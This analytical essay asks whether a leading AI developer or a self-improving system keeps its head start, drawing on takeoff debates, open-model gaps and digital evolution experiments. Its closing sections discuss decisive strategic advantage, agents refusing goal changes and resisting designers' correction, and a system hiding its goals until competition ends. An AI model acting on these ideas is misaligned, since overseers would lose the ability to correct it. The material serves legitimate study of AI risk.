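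Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. Tools have always helped to make better tools, he wrote, but bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

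The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson did not think a few more insights would have saved the team. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

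Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. Unequal resources widen the gap, as does cumulative advantage, where past wins make future wins easier. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products narrow it. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily in those cases.

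Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and an AI's ability to seize poorly defended computers and defend them against other AIs. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

AI could weaken Hanson's point about the community of builders more than his other points. A company running millions of capable AI researchers would have a large community in its own data centers and could benefit from it without publishing anything. It would still lack the variety of problems that outside users bring, and it would still buy its chips from other firms. Hanson's point about leaks has held up well so far, because a company that sells access to its models gives rivals something to learn from, whereas UberTool was supposed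 to sell almost nothing until it was ready.

### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argues that whether one project gains this advantage before the others depends largely on whether the takeoff is shorter than the usual delay between rivals.

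The growth law gives rough estimates of how a lead changes. Suppose the follower has equal compute but is three months behind, and software can improve a thousandfold in total, with the first doubling taking six months. If *r* = 1.2, the leader's software is 2.6 times as good as the follower's when the leader reaches the ceiling. If *r* = 1.5, it is more than eight times as good. In both cases the follower reaches the ceiling three months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage within that time. A factor of 2.6 for three months does not look like enough to dominate the world, though nobody knows what factor would be.

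Having twice the compute matters far more than starting three months earlier. With *r* = 1.2 and no copying, a leader with twice the compute has software about 80 times as good as the follower's when it reaches the ceiling, and the follower needs another three years to get there. A decisive advantage therefore depends more on who has more compute, and on whether rivals can still copy, than on who is a few months ahead.

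Tom Davidson applies the same kind of reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI can do all work, including physical work, more output pays for more labor, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson uses the growth law above with *r* = 2 and the size of the economy in place of research. A country that started with 80% of the leader's economy would grow less than fivefold while the leader grew a hundredfold. Eventually the leader would produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

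The first objection Davidson raises to the argument is trade. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. To do that, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a single country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

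No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade in something like chip-making equipment would hurt a country's economy. Davidson argues that the loss would be temporary and that a leader could decouple gradually. His argument depends heavily on the growth rates he assumes. If output doubles every few weeks, a threefold loss of output would take a month or two to recover, but at today's rates it would take decades.

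Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the claim that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A single graph in OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model made such systems much easier for others to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by telling workers in countries such as Germany how to build robots in their own factories, and those countries would then have the robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

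A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes this. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, no human knows the important secrets and no human spy can get near them, so leaks will fall sharply. The commenter adds that a country far enough into an intelligence explosion would be hard to hack, and that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else.

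That applies better to secrets inside the laboratory than to products. Rivals can take apart a robot that a country exports, and they can train on the answers of a model it rents out. The leader could stop exporting, but it would then face the cost Davidson describes. Secrecy of this kind would most help a leader that can keep growing on its own for a while, which again means one with a lot of hardware.

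Davidson also considers another route to dominance, through resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would be dominant however fast its rivals' software improved. He thinks this could lock in an existing dominant position, but might not create one unless a modest lead were enough for a country to take nearly everything.

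### The gap in late 2026

The best available test of these positions is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have much less compute than the American leaders but plenty of opportunity to copy them.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones. He takes an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was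 177 days behind.

The delay depends on when models are released. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the delay then grew by a day every day. For earlier models, Raschka finds delays at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no clear trend.

Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its own measurements of general capability. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, covers hacking and computer defense, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mozilla, a software nonprofit that campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

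| Measured by | Date | Ability | Delay of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The real delays are probably longer. Raschka notes that developers may have had models at the same level for some time before releasing them. Open models also look better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts them 4 to 6 months behind on these tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but that model has one of the longer delays on Raschka's list, so the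 choice of test can even reverse the trend.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a follower with the leader's algorithms and a tenth of its machines should be a year behind. Ho's figures suggest a compute gap of this size, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But a delay of three to seven months corresponds to a shortfall in effective compute of only 1.8 to 3.8 times, so something beyond shared algorithms is making up the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 6. This is consistent with Ho's guess that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold.

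On the private benchmarks, the same calculation leaves a factor of only about 1.5 to 2. The true figure for copying could be anywhere in this range, because the calculation treats ability as a simple function of effective compute and Moonshot's budget may differ from those of the two companies Ho compares.

A less certain estimate supports the same conclusion. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match a level someone else has already reached falls by up to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold for progress at the frontier. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need less than seven months to catch up to any given model. A commenter objects that the estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Those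 models were easy to match with less compute, so the estimate may not apply to efficient ones.

The measured gaps so far fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. A tenfold disadvantage in hardware has left followers months behind, and the delay has not kept growing as it would if every developer worked alone. But this is weak evidence about what happens once a self-improvement loop takes off, because people still do most of the research and the loop adds little to anyone's speed. Ho expects that to change in the next few years. Companies at the frontier can run more copies of better models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

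A gap can also widen while the delay stays the same. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind the frontier, less than its predecessors had been, but added that "the months are denser now". This fits the head-start calculation, in which the same delay produces a larger gap when the leader grows faster.

Forecasts of the gap disagree. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. That is hard to believe, because the companies making open models learn partly from the closed ones. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because tighter chip rules limit Chinese companies' compute and American companies have strengthened their defenses against distillation.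 If the gap widens in 2027, those measures will be an obvious explanation, and it will be hard to tell from benchmark scores alone whether the leaders' own AI researchers contributed.

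## Experiments on whether evolution erases its starting point

Rival companies copy one another, so the gap between them cannot show whether improvement alone erases initial differences. In a laboratory, researchers can start populations from different ancestors, keep them apart and repeat the experiment many times.

Biologists call this "replaying life's tape", after a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989) by the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould argued that if the history of life were rewound and run again, the result would be very different. He thought nobody could carry out the test, but bacteria and self-copying programs evolve fast enough for researchers to run a small version of it.

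### Adaptation, chance and history

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) developed the standard method using the bacterium *E. coli*. *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) describes its two phases. First, 12 populations with the same ancestor evolved separately for 2,000 generations on glucose. Travisano's team then took three clones from each population, 36 in all, and evolved their descendants for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

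The final value of any trait, such as fitness or cell size, then has three components:

$$y_{ij} = \bar{x} + A + H_i + C_{ij}.$$

Here *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the trait's value in the *j*-th population descended from ancestor *i*, and $\bar{x}$ is its average among the ancestors. Adaptation, *A*, is the average change across all the populations. History, *H<sub>i</sub>*, is the extra amount shared by all descendants of ancestor *i*. Chance, *C<sub>ij</sub>*, is the remainder, which makes populations with the same ancestor differ. The spread of *H<sub>i</sub>* across the ancestors is the history effect, the variation among evolved populations due to their different ancestors.

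Suppose two ancestors score 10 and 20. If the first one's descendants end at 39, 40 and 41 and the second one's at 40, 41 and 42, the average score has risen by 25.5 through adaptation, and the gap due to history between the two groups' averages has shrunk from 10 to 1. If the second one's descendants end at 49, 50 and 51 instead, adaptation is 30 and the gap is still 10. Adaptation is then three times as large as the gap, so an experiment can show that adaptation outweighs history without showing that evolution erases the starting point.

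Travisano and colleagues found that evolution in the same environment nearly erased initial differences in fitness among populations of bacteria. According to Travisano's dissertation, the 12 populations had improved almost identically on glucose but varied in their responses to new nutrients such as maltose. Cell size, which had little to do with fitness, depended more on history and chance. Later experiments with yeast and several other microbes found the same pattern, in which selection reduces differences in the traits it acts on strongly and leaves differences in other traits largely unchanged.

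Travisano and colleagues suspected that a much longer first phase might leave differences too deep for selection to remove. More than twenty years later, Blount and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, still listed how earlier divergence affects later convergence as a question for further study. Digital organisms made this question practical to test, because they can go through tens of thousands of generations.

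### Replaying evolution in software

In an earlier paper, *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved evolved populations of digital organisms (evolving computer programs) into new environments. The programs adapted quickly, but their history remained a significant factor in their fitness. It mattered more when the new environment was more like the old one.

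Bundy and colleagues also varied how long the ancestors had already evolved. They used Avida, in which programs run faster if they perform certain logical operations. Ten populations descended from one program that could copy itself but perform none of these operations. They evolved separately for 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), an average of about 66,000 generations, and the environment rewarded 38 operations. The researchers took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, which gave them 30 ancestors with shallow, intermediate or deep histories.

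Each ancestor then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, for a total of 600 replays lasting 100,000 updates each. In the "overlapping" environment, programs earned extra speed for the original 38 operations and for 38 new ones. In the "orthogonal" environment, they earned it only for the new ones.

| History before the move | Overlapping environment | Orthogonal environment |
|---|---|---|
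| Shallow | Adaptation contributed several times as much to fitness as history | Adaptation contributed more than history |
| Deep | History contributed as much as adaptation, or slightly more | Adaptation still contributed more than history |

In the orthogonal environment, the effect of adaptation exceeded that of even the deepest history within a few thousand updates. In the overlapping environment, it had not done so after 100,000. In all ten lineages, a deep history reduced later adaptation more in the overlapping environment than in the orthogonal one. The chance of all ten agreeing by luck is about 1 in 500.

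Bundy and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the programs could carry over. In the overlapping environment, their old abilities still brought extra speed, so a lineage that had done well in the first phase kept its advantage. A longer first phase produced higher fitness and bigger fitness differences between lineages. In the orthogonal environment, the old abilities brought no extra speed, and fitness collapsed when the programs arrived. Wagenaar and Adami found that populations quickly lost the ability to perform operations that no longer earned a reward. In his dissertation, *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, Bundy (2021) also reports that the depth of history and the novelty of the environment influenced whether gains in the new environment helped or harmed fitness in the old one.

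None of these results shows evolution erasing its starting point. In the orthogonal environment, history had a smaller effect than adaptation, but the effect persisted and grew with the depth of the history. The evidence against erasure is even clearer in the overlapping environment, where, after a shallow history, ancestry caused larger fitness differences between lineages at the end of the second phase than at the beginning. Bundy and colleagues measured fitness on a logarithmic scale, so the ratios between lineages had widened, even though every population had improved and adaptation was by far the largest effect.

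A good start may help a population find further improvements. Bundy and colleagues suggest that code for old operations can serve as building blocks for new ones. Wagenaar and Adami found that populations that had evolved few abilities in their first environment were unable to acquire them in the second. Here, a head start seems more likely to grow than to fade.

Even identical starts lead to different outcomes. Bundy's ten original populations had the same ancestor and the same environment, but the differences in fitness between them increased over time. In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam had run Cosmos, a system similar to Tierra, 19 times with the same ancestors and settings, changing only the random numbers. No run differed significantly from another in how its measurements changed from one point to the next, but the small differences added up to significantly different outcomes.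 Taylor and Hallam recommend at least nine runs before drawing conclusions from an experiment with Cosmos. A single run from each starting point can't show whether a difference is due to the start or to luck.

### Different processors

In these replays, every program ran on the same simulated processor. Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, varied the processor's instruction set, which determines the basic operations a program can use and how they work. The experiment is therefore more like comparing chip designs or programming languages than comparing fast and slow machines.

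Bryson and Ofria made 25 modified versions of Avida's processor and ran 200 populations of each version in each of seven environments, for a total of 35,000 populations, not counting the comparison groups. Each population evolved for 100,000 updates, or about 12,000 generations on average.

Two changes helped in most environments. One let a program specify which of the processor's registers (small storage slots for numbers) an instruction should read and write. In the environment with the most tasks (77 logical operations), this raised the median score from 18% of the maximum to 51%. The other split a combined input-and-output instruction in two, and raised the score in the same environment from 56% to 68%.

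Seventeen of the 25 versions made no systematic difference. They included processors with up to 16 registers instead of three, new ways of labeling places in a program, and new instructions for searching it. The additional registers enlarged the instruction set by half, which gave random mutation many more possibilities to search, but the populations adapted about as well as before. Six other versions had extra instructions for controlling the order of execution, which helped in some environments and hurt in another.

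Bryson and Ofria then compared the original processor with one that combined features from all six groups of changes.

| Environment | Median score, original processor | Median score, combined processor |
|---|---|---|
| 9 logical operations | 83% | 95% |
| 9 operations with limited rewards | 91% | 94% |
| 77 logical operations | 19% | 55% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 20% | 46% |
| Producing 12 target numbers | 15% | 15% |
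| Following a marked path | Under 1% | About 1% |
| Sorting ten numbers | Under 1% | 0% |

The gap between the two processors was small on the easiest tasks, where both were close to the maximum, and largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Neither made progress on the hardest tasks. A single test could therefore make the processor look irrelevant or decisive, depending on how hard the test was.

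Bryson and Ofria think the fall to zero in sorting mostly reflects the loss of an accidental reward. Random numbers are sometimes partly in order already, so a program could occasionally earn a reward by repeating its input unchanged. With the combined input-and-output instruction, a single mutation could be enough to do this. Once Bryson and Ofria had split the instruction, repeating the input took two coordinated mutations and twice as much running time.

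Bryson and Ofria conclude that evolution is surprisingly robust to changes in the processor, which is right for most of the changes they tested. But a few design choices did matter, and evolution did not make up for them, at least within 12,000 generations. The programs could not change the processor they ran on. A digital mind that could redesign its own hardware, or pay someone else to, would not be limited in this way.

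### Choices that evolution could not undo

A population can also be stuck with a choice in its own code. Dorn, Nealson and Adami (2011) found examples in *Monomer Abundance Distribution Patterns as a Universal Biosignature*, a study of how to recognize life on other planets. They expected life to leave a recognizable mixture of chemical building blocks in its surroundings, and used Avida to test whether evolution reliably produces such a pattern. In Avida, the building blocks were the 29 instructions available to the programs.

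The researchers wrote two ancestors by hand and made them as different as possible. One had 20 instructions and the other had 55, and they copied themselves using different instructions. From each ancestor, the researchers evolved 25 populations at each of seven mutation rates, for a total of 350 populations, over 4,000 generations.

The two groups converged in most respects. Instructions useful for calculation became common in both, and instructions that often kill a program when they appear by mutation became rare. The mutation rate made little difference until it was so high that most offspring had at least one error. At the highest rate, the programs lost their ability to calculate and became very short, whichever ancestor they had.

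But some of the ancestors' choices survived. The loop that copies a program has to count its steps. One ancestor counted up and the other down, and their descendants generally kept doing the same. The groups also kept different instructions for jumping back to the start of the loop. Dorn and colleagues never saw a switch from counting up to counting down, which would take several mutations at once, any one of which would be fatal alone.

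To see roughly why, suppose the switch needs three particular changes, and each copied instruction has a 1% chance of being replaced by one of the 29 instructions at random. Each change then occurs in about one in 2,900 copies, but all three occur together in only one in 24 billion. A population of 3,600 programs makes about 14 million copies in 4,000 generations, so about one run in 1,700 would produce the switch. If the switch needed only two changes, a typical run would produce it once or twice.

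This is a case of a design that exists but that a lineage cannot reach. It did little harm here because counting down works about as well as counting up, but the same mechanism could preserve a bad choice if too much of the program came to depend on it.

An editor who understands the code could make all three changes in one step. The difficulty for such an editor lies much less in the number of simultaneous changes than in thinking of them. Two studies from 2026 help answer whether language models would think of these changes.

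### Programs evolved by language models

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, run inside a simulated computer and try to crash one another, and the last one running wins. The researchers started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the model repeatedly rewrote warriors to produce one that could beat all its predecessors in that run.

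Kumar and colleagues then tested each round's winner against 317 other human-written warriors and used its scores as a profile of its behavior. Over the rounds, the winners defeated or tied more of these opponents, and the profiles from the 96 runs became more alike. But when the researchers converted each program's text into a list of numbers representing its content, the runs' code differed as much at the end as at the beginning. They compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

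The convergence in behavior was weak. It did not appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. On the logarithmic curve they fitted, the runs would converge only as much between rounds 10 and 100 as they did between rounds 1 and 10.

The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the starting point had disappeared. Every run began with a different warrior, so the differences among the runs combine the effects of the starting warrior and of chance. Repeated runs from the same warrior would have separated the two effects. All the runs used the same language model, which might have steered them toward the same strategies whatever the start. Two warriors can also have similar profiles but fight in different ways, because the profile records only the results of battles.

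A contest between programs may not have a single best endpoint. When each new warrior had to beat only the previous winner, many loops appeared in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Making each warrior face all its predecessors reduced these loops by 77%. Part of the convergence may therefore come from testing warriors against a growing set of opponents.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied how language models change programs without selection. They asked a model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, and accepted every valid change. The programs were instructions for an agent moving around a grid. To measure structure, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its loops and conditions but leaves out details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

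In 150 such chains, with 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs, the typical chain visited about ten skeletons, while chains of random mutations visited about 143 on average. Many of the language model's chains ended up alternating between the same few programs.

The model's pull toward a few favorite forms is weaker evidence for erasure than it first appears, because Gurkan and colleagues counted how often a chain returned to its own earlier forms and did not test whether chains from different starts ended in the same place. Some of their results suggest that the starting point can persist. With one wording, which asked for "a small mutation", chains visited an average of 1.7 skeletons in 300 steps, so most of them never left a single skeleton. The count seems to include the starting program, because the most varied chain had 301 different programs after 300 steps. If so,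 a chain with only one skeleton kept its starting program's structure throughout.

The number of skeletons explored depended heavily on both the prompt and the model. A prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" produced about 140 skeletons, nearly as many as random mutation, but prompts with seemingly similar meanings could give very different results. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept to one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225. Models explored more with reasoning than without it. The strongest current models may therefore explore much more, though each combination of model and prompt in this comparison was run only once.

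The two studies reached different conclusions about whether code converges, but they measured different things. Kumar and colleagues also used a search method that deliberately preserved different types of warrior, and the search got worse when they removed it. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may sometimes hide the model's tendency toward uniform structures without removing it. Their experiment cannot settle this, because they never tested how the programs behaved when run.

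### What carries over to AI systems

The overlapping environment is probably the most useful comparison for AI. Developers add new tests as their systems improve, but they usually go on rewarding old abilities, such as writing correct code. A system that is already good at those keeps its advantage, and Bundy and colleagues' results suggest that its history should matter more the longer it has been building them up. A change that made current abilities worthless would reduce the importance of existing leads, but mainly by setting everyone back.

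The replays probably exaggerate how long starting points would last in AI development. The lineages in Avida could not copy from one another, while AI companies do so constantly. Avida's mutations were also random, and its programs could not abandon a bad design and start over. Developers can start over, but they may keep an inferior design for a long time because training a replacement would interrupt their progress.

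Other differences between these experiments and AI development suggest that an AI system's starting point would last longer. Avida's programs had around 100 instructions, and their descendants went through thousands of generations under a fixed test. A large AI system has many more parts that can come to depend on an early choice, and has so far gone through far fewer rounds of improvement. The bacteria needed 1,000 generations to lose most of their starting differences, while the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 iterations.

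Experiments with AI agents have not yet separated the effects of history from those of chance as cleanly. The hyperagent runs on mathematics grading came closest, but they compared only two starting points on one task, and both used the same underlying model.

A proper replay experiment would start from several agents with different designs, or different underlying models, and run each many times under the same test. Cost is the main obstacle. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, so ten starting agents with ten runs each would cost about $2.2 million, and adding a second environment would double that. Taylor and Hallam recommend nine runs for their own system. Nine runs for each of three starting agents would cost about $600,000 here. The test would also have to be hard enough that the agents did not all reach the maximum score.

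## Whether designs and goals converge as systems rewrite themselves

The programs in the replay experiments could not choose their mutations, but a system that rewrites itself can choose its changes. It could throw out a clumsy starting design and refuse any change to its original goals. Designs might therefore converge while goals stay different.

### Whether there is one design to converge on

Yampolskiy argues that systems that reach the upper limit of intelligence would shorten their code to run faster, until they all arrived at the same smallest program. He thinks this program would resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could explain its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so the shared design would be a version that a real machine can run. A smart enough system might deduce this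 design directly from physics and mathematics, in which case its original design would have no influence on the result.

It is doubtful that optimizing for speed leads to short programs, because short programs are often slow. The simplest way to sort a million numbers is to compare every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A somewhat longer program that sorts small groups and then merges them needs about 20 million. Systems that optimize for speed will look for the program that runs fastest on their own machines, and that program can differ between kinds of machine. Different starting hardware could therefore lead to different final designs.

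Two systems might end up with different programs even if both search for the shortest one that produces a given output. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program, so both systems could stop searching without being able to tell whether a shorter one exists.

The best design also depends on what a system is for. Yampolskiy points out that a change always trades gains in some areas for losses in others, and asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A system that aims for general intelligence needs a test for intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem. Systems with other aims will weigh the tradeoffs differently and keep different designs.

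Some starting points may lead to dead ends, as in Harris's tree of programs, especially if a system never accepts a temporary loss of ability.

Yampolskiy reports a result by Matt Mahoney that limits how much information a program can gain by repeatedly rewriting itself without outside input. Anyone who has the first version can rebuild version *n* by running the process for *n* rounds, so version *n* contains only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* more bits than the first. After a million rounds, that is roughly 20 bits. Rewriting can still greatly increase a system's capability by making implicit knowledge usable. But two isolated systems can arrive at the same design only if both starting programs already implied it. Systems that learn from the outside world don't face this limit, and they might become more alike because they are learning about the same world.

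### What trained neural networks have in common

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like those shadows, and networks that learn enough from either should end up representing the same world. The proposed causes of the convergence are larger models and more varied data and tasks.

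A network represents an input as a list of numbers. These numbers aren't directly comparable between networks, so researchers compare how each network relates inputs to one another. One common test gives two networks the same inputs, finds each input's nearest neighbors in each network, and counts how many neighbors the networks share. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbors each, unrelated networks would share about one neighbor in a hundred by chance. Another measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the two networks' similarities between all pairs of inputs, however far apart they are.

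The main critical retest, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), calibrated the scores to remove similarity that would arise by chance. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), neighbor overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in centered kernel alignment disappeared. As networks grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as most similar, but there is much less evidence that the overall structure of their representations converges.

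Shi and colleagues explain the dispute by ranking the measures by how strict a form of agreement they require. The hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from one of the least strict tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that comparisons of local and global measures usually change both the scale and the kind of similarity being tested, because the local tests measure which items are related while the global ones also depend on the exact geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Researchers have only begun to test networks that predict the results of actions, as *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) does.

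This is some evidence that learning erases differences in systems' knowledge, but it doesn't show that their designs converge. The hypothesis covers networks with different architectures, so representations can become more alike while designs stay different. The evolved Core War programs similarly became more alike in behavior but not in code. People also built and trained these networks, often on overlapping data, so the similarity does not come from self-improvement. Two systems can also represent the same things as similar while pursuing different goals.

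### Rewriting can push designs apart

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports a more direct test, close to a replay experiment with AI agents. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code the last one had saved. All runs of a given task began with the same program, and only a short statement of values in the agent's instructions differed. One statement favored openness to change and told the agent to prefer bold transformations, while its opposite favored conservation. The experiment also included two other sets of values and two control conditions. Each of the six conditions was run ten times on each of six tasks, for a total of 360 runs.

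The programs started out similar and grew further apart during the sessions. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run ended with one of two search methods, while every conservation run kept a third. Every openness run also outscored every conservation run. On the game 2048, scores differed more when agents had more freedom to rewrite. The average scores under different values were spread over 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, and over 0.70 when the search engine was fixed and they could only tune it.

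Fifteen sessions are too few to show where the programs would end up. The software that ran the experiment also restored the original value statement before every session, so the agent could not remove the statement's influence.

### Why a system would protect its goals

In theory, a system might preserve its original values without anyone restoring them. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals. He also expected their designs to converge in one way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he says that powerful systems will come to behave as rational economic agents, each with a utility function that scores outcomes by desirability. Systems with inconsistent preferences waste resources. One that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles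 forever without ending up better off. Competitors exploit some of these flaws, but a system that can inspect its own code has a reason to remove every one it finds.

The contents of the utility function would not converge, however. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and is offered a change that would make it want to burn them. The agent refuses because it foresees that its future self would burn books, which is terrible by its present standards. An agent with nearly any goal would have the same reason to refuse, since the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it.

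The exceptions he gives in the lecture are odd cases, such as adding a desire for costly revenge to deter attackers. But *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes more ordinary ones. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept a partial change to its goals to avoid destruction. If so, a system keeps its goals only while it has the resources to defend them, and one that starts with poor hardware could also lose its goals.

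Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their example, an agent that plays chess for rewards discovers a command that changes its goal so that every situation counts as perfect. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose the agent scores an average of 0.6 per step by playing good chess, and that after the change it would play carelessly and score only 0.1 by the original standard. If each future step counts 90% as much as the one before, a steady score of *x* is worth 10*x* in total.

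| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| By its present goal, assuming that its behavior won't change ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change in behavior ("realistic") | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out planning optimally, every later version it creates will also act optimally by the original goal. They acknowledge that part of this is nearly true by definition. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do, which no current system does.

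Goal preservation has serious drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and try to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually, it has a reason to rewrite itself to stop learning, which would make its half-learned goals permanent.

Some philosophers reject the argument for goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent doesn't fail to take the means to its ends just by dropping a goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day, while she has the goal. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so stopping isn't a failure to pursue it.

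In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but makes a choice that will prevent it. That seems right for any agent that uses its present goal to plan ahead, as the realistic agent does. Southan doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, though, and he accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AIs to keep them. In practice, it matters which kind of agent training produces.

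### Selection and copying errors

Omohundro's argument is about a single system that makes every change deliberately. In a competing population, selection favors whatever goals lead to the most copies, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AIs. Perfect goal preservation would not prevent this. Suppose two lineages never change their goals, but one spends a tenth of its resources on something other than making copies and so grows 0.9 times as fast. Even if that lineage starts with 99% of the population, its share falls to 1% after 87 generations.

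A system that plans ahead could keep its starting goals even under strong selection by putting everything into growth and pursuing those goals only after the competition is over. It would spread as fast as a system whose only goal was to spread, so selection would not favor either one. But its goals would have to survive many rounds of copying before it could act on them.

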